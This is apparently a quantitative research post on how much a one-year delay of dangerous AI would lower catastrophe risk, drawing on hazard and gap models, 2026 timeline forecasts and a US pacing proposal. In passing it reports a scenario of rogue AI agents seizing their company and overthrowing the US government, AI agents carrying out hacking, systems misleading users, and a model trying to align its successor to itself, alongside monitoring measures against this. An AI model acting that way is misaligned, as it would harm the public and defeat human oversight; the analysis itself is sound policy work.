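If a launch at time t goes well with probability q(t) and the background hazard is λ, the chance of surviving until t and then launching well is q(t)e^(−λt). Its logarithm, ln q(t) − λt, rises as long as q′(t)/q(t) is larger than λ. So waiting lowers the total risk while q(t) grows proportionally faster than λ, and raises it after that.

Suppose the AI risk starts at 50% and shrinks by a fraction r each year, the form that Bostrom uses. Waiting then lowers the total risk until the AI risk has fallen to λ/(λ + r), where λ is the yearly risk from other sources. McAleese's estimates for these sources, which include other technologies and nuclear war, add up to a λ of about 0.09%. With r = 2%, which removes one percentage point in the first year, the total risk is lowest after a wait of 122 years, when the AI risk is down to 4.3%. McAleese guesses that the AI risk falls in a straight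 line, in which case waiting lowers the total risk for about 50 years, until alignment is solved. The first year of delay would raise the total risk only if λ were above 2%, about 22 times his estimate.

The 122-year figure is too speculative to take literally, because it assumes that the estimates hold for more than a century. The first-year comparison is more robust. Only a very large error would reverse it, unless safety research makes almost no progress.

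Bostrom points out that very fast and very slow safety progress both lead to short waits. With McAleese's λ, the best wait is 24 years if r is 20%, because the risk soon becomes negligible, and there is no reason to wait if r is 0.05%. Bostrom's waits are mostly much shorter than these because he counts deaths from ordinary causes in the background hazard, and so includes the medical benefits of AI, which "value" excludes here.

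He also expects safety progress to be uneven. Once developers have the actual system, they can study it directly and use it to speed up their own research, so he assumes a burst of progress lasting weeks or months, then about a year of fast progress, then a long slowdown. On that schedule, the months right after the system exists are worth the most. In Gan's scenario, where learning is steady, the months before are worth the most. The two views differ on how much researchers can learn only from the real system and how dangerous it is while they study it.

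### Which earlier results still hold

People who agree about the risk can still disagree about the value of delay. Someone who gives equal chances to H = 0.01 and H = 4.6 puts the overall risk at 50%, as does someone who is sure that H is 0.69. But a short pause is worth only 0.24 points a month to the first person, against 3.0 to the second. As with the contested share, worlds near either extreme add little to the value of a pause.

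But a high risk no longer makes the situation hopeless. Suppose H is 20, so the chance of survival is about one in 500 million. With a = 0.086, a 35-month pause would lower the risk to 63%, and each further month would then lower it by 3.2 points. If a were a tenth as large, the same reduction would take 29 years. People who think alignment is out of reach therefore have to argue that a is tiny, whatever they think about H.

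Suppose a pause lowers the hazard H at a monthly rate a. Each month of a short pause then reduces the risk by about aHe^(−H), which depends only on the average of a, so uncertainty about a doesn't change the value of a short pause. It does reduce the value of a long one. If the risk without a pause is 75%, a year's pause lowers it by 36 percentage points when a is 0.086, but by an average of only 29 points when a is equally likely to be zero or twice that.

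Uncertainty about when dangerous AI will arrive matters only if safety research makes fast progress before then. At McAleese's rate, the hazard takes 24 years to halve, so a ten-year error in the arrival date changes H by only about a quarter and barely changes the value of a year's delay. If research already progressed at Gan's rate, the same error would change H by a factor of 30,000. The outcome at most possible arrival dates would then be either safe or lost, so a year's delay would be worth little, as the gap model implies when the spread is wide.

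In the gap model, a pure delay can't do any harm, because its value is a probability and a probability can't be negative. This result fails completely in a hazard model, where the value is negative if waiting exposes people to more danger than the research removes. Bostrom lists other ways for a pause to backfire, and several of them would raise the hazard in these formulas. Development may move to less careful companies or countries, which raises the step hazard. A pause that comes too early may also make people unwilling to accept another one when the systems become dangerous.

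## What the forecasts of 2026 imply for a year's delay

The overlap formula needs one curve for the capability date and another for the alignment date. In 2026, forecasters published a great deal about the capability date and almost nothing about the alignment date, although the value of a year's delay depends equally on both.

### What the forecasts are forecasts of

Nobody forecasts the capability date, C, directly. Forecasters pick milestones that are easier to define, and these lie at different distances from C. The AI Futures Project uses three on the way to superintelligence:

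- An *Automated Coder* exists when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.
- A *Superhuman AI Researcher* exists when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI.
- *Top-Expert-Dominating AI* is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

In *AI 2040*, Lifland's median estimate of the time from automated coding to AI able to take over was one year, if companies race at nearly full speed. So a date for the Automated Coder is probably somewhat too early for C. A date for Top-Expert-Dominating AI may be too late, because an AI does not have to beat experts at everything to take control from people.

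Forecasts also differ in whether they allow for a slowdown. Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project has forecast what happens if development goes as fast as is technically feasible. That is the right input for the gap model, because C is the date without the delay. A person who answers "when will AGI arrive?" may already have allowed for the chance that governments slow it down. Adding a year to that date would then count part of the delay twice.

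### A year of revisions

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full coding automation about three to five years later than the team's previous model had, largely because the team had become less optimistic about how much AI speeds up research before that point.

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, then moved the dates earlier again. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Much of the change came from the "time horizon" measured by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. The time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes at a given success rate. Kokotajlo now thought it was doubling every 4 months instead of every 5.5, and he lowered the horizon he thinks an Automated Coder needs from three years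 to one.

In August the AI Futures Project added a method that uses "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. Its simplest version takes three numbers, and Kokotajlo's median estimates show how it works:

1. Uplift is 2 today, so the quantity "uplift minus one" is 1.
2. That quantity doubles every 5 months.
3. An Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20, so the quantity has to reach 19.

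Going from 1 to 19 takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028, but the inputs are much less certain than this date suggests. Kokotajlo regards 1.04 as something like a lower bound on today's uplift, and starting from there gives spring 2030. A doubling time of 3.5 months, which the team derived from surveys of Anthropic's staff, gives November 2027. Changing one input at a time therefore moves the date within a range of two and a half years. The team was encouraged that two other methods, based on time horizons and on company revenue, gave similar dates.

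The largest revision came in November. On 5 November, METR reported on an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic. As The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) describes it, scores on Anthropic's capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

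Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that an AI-driven acceleration of this size was five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*, the scenario the group published in 2025. In August they had judged that AI was progressing at 70–90% of that scenario's speed. All of them now forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive during 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. According to the blog thezvi, Lifland's previous median was about 2030, and Kokotajlo had given a speed-up of this size only about a 4% chance.

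### How much the November evidence can bear

Several other people shortened their forecasts that month, but many of them were reacting to the same report, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that Anthropic redacted the most important data, which its co-founder Sam McCandlish called proprietary. The people involved also form a small circle. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, is married to Paul Christiano, a researcher on OpenAI's board whose forecast alarmed many people. Cotra has herself warned that some evidence, taken naively, implies extreme superintelligence within a year, but she agreed that the debate urgently needs far more concrete evidence.

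Christiano's forecast concerns a different event from the others. According to Häggström's (2026) summary of his appearance on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, he thinks it plausible that within 6 to 12 months a rogue group of AI agents gains control of its own company, spreads across the internet and overthrows the US government. In that scenario, dangerous capability arrives early and alignment comes too late. He stressed that the timing is highly uncertain, and thezvi's *AI #194* quotes him as speaking of a "material risk", which is a much weaker claim than a median forecast. Someone who gives dangerous AI a 10% chance of arriving within a year can still have a median arrival date in the 2030s. Mother Jones calls the idea of an overthrown government by May an outlier even among people who worry about AI takeover, most of whom expect such risks to be a few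 years away.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, revised his forecast for a further reason. He now thinks that AI able to improve itself without people is more likely to become possible in 2027 than in 2028, according to NDTV's *AI Could Start Improving Itself By 2027* (2026). He cites a test in which 24 human experts and various AI models worked on eight AI-development tasks. The best model beat the human baseline at about a thirtieth of the experts' cost. The test measures how well people and models design experiments and interpret the results, but not how well they choose problems, which may be the harder part of research.

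The opposing evidence comes from work inside other companies. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares forecasts with data that OpenAI and Google have released on how their own staff use AI. The length of real tasks that OpenAI's systems complete with an 80% success rate grew far more slowly between June and October than the *AI 2027* scenario or an extension of METR's chart would predict. Naam attributes the gap to benchmarks favouring tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, while real work is messier. He uses little data from Anthropic, because it has not released comparable detail. METR's report and Naam's analysis could both be right, because they cover different companies and measure different things.

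In the METR report, Anthropic employees using the best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, but measured progress was only about twice as fast. The employees may have overrated their productivity, or other steps in research may limit the gain.

Zvi Mowshowitz takes a middle position. He puts the probability of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and thinks some people are now updating too far. He would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

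### How wide the beliefs are

The table lists the forecasts with the percentiles their authors gave.

| Who and when | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Median answers of 59 AI safety leaders, February 2026 | AI that can fully automate over 90% of the jobs of 2025 | 25% by 2030, 50% by 2033 |
| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | Automated Coder | 50% by mid-2028 |
| Lifland, April 2026 | Automated Coder | 50% by mid-2030 |
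| Halstead, August 2026 | Automated Coder | 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 |
| Kokotajlo, August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 50% before 2029 |
| Lifland, Halstead, Kokotajlo and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely during 2027 |
| The same group, November 2026 | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Scott Alexander, on his blog | AI able to do 90% of knowledge work | 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034, 75% by 2045 |

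Brendan Halstead, who co-wrote the AI Futures updates, is less confident than the group's model that AI will soon fully automate coding. The model gave a 70% chance of this by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He lowered both figures, partly because the model may have missed some factors, and gives a 20% chance that it won't happen until after 2035.

Alexander's quartiles in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* are more spread out on the late side, with 7 years between the first quartile and the median and 11 between the median and the third. He attributes the early side to the chance that AI speeds up its own development, and the dates after 2045 to the remaining chance that he is wrong about everything.

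Kokotajlo's and Lifland's January 2026 forecasts for superintelligence were even wider. Kokotajlo's 10th and 90th percentiles were 2027 and 2195, and Lifland's were 2028 and 2165. Ord's interval of 3 to 100 years is therefore less unusual than it looked.

In the survey of safety leaders, the middle half of the 59 respondents gave median dates between 2031 and 2036. Treating those five years as the full uncertainty is a common mistake, because they measure only how much the respondents disagree, and each respondent was also uncertain. The median answers for the 25% date and the 50% date were three years apart. If the belief behind them is a bell curve, its standard deviation is about 4.4 years. The survey also leaves out people who think the danger is remote, since few of them go on to lead AI safety organisations.

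Researchers outside that circle have forecast much later dates. In 2023, 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues were surveyed about when all human work could be automated. The middle half of their answers for the year by which this had a 50% chance of happening ranged from about 2045 to after 2120. Full automation is a more demanding milestone than dangerous AI, and researchers would probably give earlier dates today.

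This year Lifland moved his median for a Superhuman AI Researcher by about three years because of one report. If a single piece of evidence can shift a careful forecaster's median that much, a belief about C with a standard deviation of about a year is probably too confident.

### Almost nobody forecasts the alignment date

The August update from the AI Futures Project gives dates for three levels of capability but none for alignment. The February survey covered the years by which AGI has a 25% and a 50% chance of arriving, and the probability of an existential catastrophe, but not the year in which people will know how to prevent one.

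The most direct forecast is still 2037, which comes from a few people's guesses at the London meeting in 2022. The only other evidence is the Metaculus question on the control problem, which covers whether a solution will come before weak AGI but not when it will come. Weak AGI may itself arrive years before C.

This is partly because the alignment date is harder to extrapolate. Capability forecasters can extend trends in task length, benchmark scores, revenue or coding speed. Alignment has no comparable series, since good behaviour by weak models may not carry over to stronger ones, and people disagree about what would count as a solution.

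Estimates of risk are not enough to determine the value of a year's delay. The median respondent in the February survey put the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 at 25%, but people with the same risk estimate can value a year's delay very differently.

Halstead thinks poor alignment might limit how useful AI is for coding, because companies gain less from systems that mislead their users or cut corners. If so, dangerous AI would come later in worlds where alignment is hard, and the spread of the gap between the two dates would be smaller than the formula for independent dates gives.

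### Three beliefs and the value of a year

There is so little evidence about when alignment will arrive that the best one can do is run the formula with different alignment dates and see how much the answer changes. The three beliefs below are invented for illustration. Each gives a 50% chance that the world is contested, and in contested worlds the arrival dates of alignment and dangerous AI follow independent bell curves.

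| Belief | Capability date (standard deviation) | Alignment date (standard deviation) | Median gap and spread (years) | Alignment late, in contested worlds | Value of delay (points per year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close race | Mid-2028 (1.5 years) | 2031 (4 years) | 2.5 and 4.3 | 72% | 3.9 |
| Mid-century | 2050 (20 years) | 2040 (15 years) | −10 and 25 | 34% | 0.7 |
| Late alignment | Mid-2028 (1.5 years) | 2060 (10 years) | 31.5 and 10.1 | 99.9% | 0.015 |

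For the close race, the gap has a standard deviation of √(1.5² + 4²), or 4.27 years. Zero is 2.5/4.27 = 0.59 standard deviations from the median, where the standard normal density is 0.336. Dividing that density by 4.27 years gives 7.9% per year in contested worlds, and half of that is 3.9 percentage points.

The close-race and late-alignment beliefs have the same capability curve, yet a year's delay is worth about 250 times as much under one as under the other. Two people could agree on every forecast in the earlier table and still disagree this much about the value of a delay, because nearly all the published evidence is about when dangerous AI will arrive and not about when alignment will.

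Someone with the mid-century belief expects alignment to arrive first but still gains from a delay, because the dates are so uncertain that alignment is late in about a third of the contested worlds. However, the probability is spread over decades, so each year contains little of it.

The late-alignment figure is sensitive to its assumptions, like every value from the far end of a bell curve. Someone who puts 90% probability on the late-alignment belief and 10% on the close race should value a year at 0.4 points, about 27 times as much as the late-alignment belief alone implies.

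The close-race capability curve agrees with the November forecasts near its centre but not in its tails. It gives dangerous AI a 37% chance of arriving before 2028, within the 35–65% that Lifland and his co-authors give Top-Expert-Dominating AI. But it gives almost no chance that dangerous AI arrives in 2033 or later, whereas Halstead gave a 20% chance that even coding automation would arrive after January 2035. If a fifth of the probability moved to dates after 2040, the value of a year's delay would fall by a fifth, to 3.1 points. The curve also puts 14% of its probability on dates before the end of November 2026, which had already passed. Removing the past dates from both curves and rescaling them raises the value to about 5 points, so the two corrections roughly cancel out.

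### The same calculation with published percentiles

The table replaces the invented capability curves with published percentiles but keeps the three alignment beliefs and the 50% contested share. For Alexander's quartiles, the calculation spreads each quarter of the probability evenly over its years. The first quarter ends at the close of 2027 and the last in 2100. For the safety leaders, the calculation uses a bell curve centred on 2033 with a standard deviation of 4.4 years.

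| Alignment date (standard deviation) | Invented capability curve | Safety leaders' median answers | Alexander's quartiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2031 (4 years) | 3.9 | 3.2 | 2.1 |
| 2040 (15 years) | 0.7 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| 2060 (10 years) | 0.015 | 0.09 | 0.3 |

With Alexander's quartiles, the highest value is only about seven times the lowest, instead of 250 times. His wide belief about C lowers the value of a year for someone who expects alignment soon, because dangerous AI would often come too early or too late for one year to matter. It raises the value for someone who expects alignment around 2060, since dangerous AI might not come until then either. Even if every date after 2045 contributed nothing, a year would still be worth about 0.1 points to that person, six times as much as with the narrow curve.

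For someone who accepts broad capability forecasts and has no firm view on alignment, a year's delay is therefore worth about 0.3 to 3 points. AI may become dangerous before it reaches either milestone, so the capability dates behind this range may be somewhat late. The estimates are proportional to the contested share, so using 25% instead of 50% halves every entry.

### What shorter timelines change

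Many people treated the November forecasts as a reason to pause at once. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog thezvi, has not seen a plan that could make superintelligence built in 2027 likely to go well, and concludes that people need more time. In the gap model, shorter timelines raise the risk but do not necessarily raise the value of a year's delay.

Suppose C were known exactly, under the close-race belief about alignment. If dangerous AI arrives in mid-2028, alignment is late in 73% of contested worlds and a year's delay is worth 4.1 points. If dangerous AI arrives in mid-2027, alignment is late in 81% of them, but a year's delay is worth only 3.4 points. The extra risk in the 2027 case comes from worlds in which alignment is several years late, so removing it takes a longer delay.

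The log-uniform belief about alignment gives the opposite result. A year's delay is worth 4.8 points if dangerous AI is three years away and 7.2 points if it is two years away. Whether short timelines make a one-year pause more urgent therefore depends on whether alignment could be solved very soon, and the evidence about AI progress inside Anthropic does not settle that.

Whether AI also speeds up alignment research matters even more. If AI doubled the speed of all research, every remaining interval would halve, including the gap. A gap distribution that is half as wide is twice as high at zero, so a calendar year of delay would be worth twice as much, or 7.9 points in the close race, while the chance of catastrophe would stay the same. But METR measured progress in capabilities, and alignment may not keep pace. According to thezvi, GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, underperforms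 on safety research tasks.

### An extra year or two

The best-known argument for a short delay comes from Amodei. After AI agents carried out several hacking incidents in 2026, he called on all the leading laboratories to slow down together to gain an extra year or two for alignment and testing. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed with it. Amodei has since written a second essay, which, according to thezvi, sets out a five-part vision for AI legislation.

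The gap model can put rough numbers on that year or two:

| Belief | One extra year (points) | Two extra years (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Close race | 4.2 | 8.7 |
| Mid-century | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| Late alignment | 0.02 | 0.04 |

Amodei's case for delay is strong for people who think alignment is probably a few years away, and on that view a second year of delay is worth slightly more than the first. The case is weak for someone who expects alignment to take until 2060, but that person should object to the length of the delay he proposes rather than to delay itself.

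He has estimated a 25% chance of things going very badly. If that is right, no delay can lower the risk by more than 25 percentage points, and a two-year delay that lowered it by 8.7 points would cut it by about a third.

If Chinese developers kept going at full speed, a year's pause in the United States would postpone C by less than a year. The AI Futures Project thinks this loss of delay is smaller than it seems, because Chinese companies learn from the outputs of American models and could steal their designs. Slower American progress would leave them with weaker models to copy.

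### From 75% to 40%

A much larger number comes from a proposal for American regulation, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. It responds to an open letter in which more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support tools for pacing AI development. Under the group's preferred system, safety-case-based pacing, independent assessors get the same access as a company's employees and estimate the existential risk that the company will cause in the coming period. The government forbids the company to exceed a ceiling on that risk. Gan's 75% and 40% come from the group's hypothetical example of how this might work, in which the full-speed takeoff, from the Automated Coder to Top-Expert-Dominating AI, lasts 18 months. The group assumes that the United States could stay ahead of China under the system, and it calculates that a total risk of 40%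 would mean an average of roughly 1% per month for each of three leading companies.

If the system delayed dangerous AI by one year, the drop from 75% to 40% would make that year worth 35 points, about nine times the figure for the close race. The group says it is highly uncertain about both the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of alignment, so the example is not a forecast. It still reflects a view of how much careful pacing could achieve, and raises the question of what would have to be true for a year to make that much difference.

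Part of the difference is timing, because the values under the three beliefs are for a delay decided on in 2026, without knowing when C will be. The proposal applies once companies have automated coding, when dangerous AI is perhaps a year or so away and its date is uncertain by months instead of decades. Under the mid-century belief, learning that dangerous AI will arrive in 2040 raises the value of a year's delay from 0.7 to 1.3 points. If people can also see that alignment has not arrived, that rules out the worlds in which it has. The value then rises to 2.7 points, assuming that half of the uncontested worlds are assured and half are out of reach. Under the close race, learning that dangerous AI will arrive in mid-2028 and that alignment is still missing raises the value from 3.9 to 6.6 points.

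A narrow forecast for when dangerous AI arrives therefore makes a delay more valuable, but it cannot produce 35 points unless the forecast for alignment is narrow too. Suppose alignment in contested worlds arrives six months after dangerous AI on average, with a standard deviation of six months. The gap is then between zero and one year in 68% of those worlds, so with a 50% contested share a year's delay removes 34 points, close to the group's figure. Someone might believe this if they expect AI researchers to solve alignment during the takeoff itself, but the solution would have to come within about 18 months of dangerous AI in nearly every contested world.

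The other explanation is that the system does much more than add time, as the group's own numbers suggest. Three companies that each cause a risk of exactly 1% per month reach a total of 40% after about 17 months, which is no longer than the full-speed takeoff. So the regulation could keep the total to 40% without adding any time, provided it cut each company's monthly risk from about 2.6% to 1%. For the total to be 40% after 30 months, each company's risk would have to average about 0.6% per month.

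To achieve that, the group says, companies could agree to use AI designs that are ten times less efficient but easier to oversee, pay for close monitoring of the AI systems they use internally, and withdraw a model caught trying to align its successor to itself. In the gap model, some of these measures make alignment arrive earlier. Others reduce the chance that late alignment ends in catastrophe, which the model fixes at 100%.

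The group also doubts that all extra months are equally valuable. A simpler rule would limit capability research to a fixed share of each company's computing power, but most of the time gained would come at low levels of capability. The group would rather gain time late in the takeoff, when moving quickly is riskier and stronger AI systems can help with alignment. An alternative rule would let companies use only models at least nine months old for AI research, which would slow progress more at higher levels of capability.

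Assessors might not be able to deliver such a large reduction. The group warns that companies would press them to call AI systems safe and that a hostile government could misuse the assessments. It adds that a monthly ceiling gives companies little reason to invest in long-term alignment research. If companies didn't invest in it, the ceiling would lower each month's risk without bringing the alignment date any closer, and the 40% would depend on companies staying careful until alignment arrived.

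The 35 points are therefore a poor guide to the value of a year's delay. In his hazard model, Gan attributes the whole reduction to a 12-month pause, which is why a year is worth so much in his results. If half of the 35 points came from safer designs and better monitoring, the remaining 17 or so would still be about four times the close-race figure, but they would depend on a belief that alignment arrives very soon after dangerous AI.
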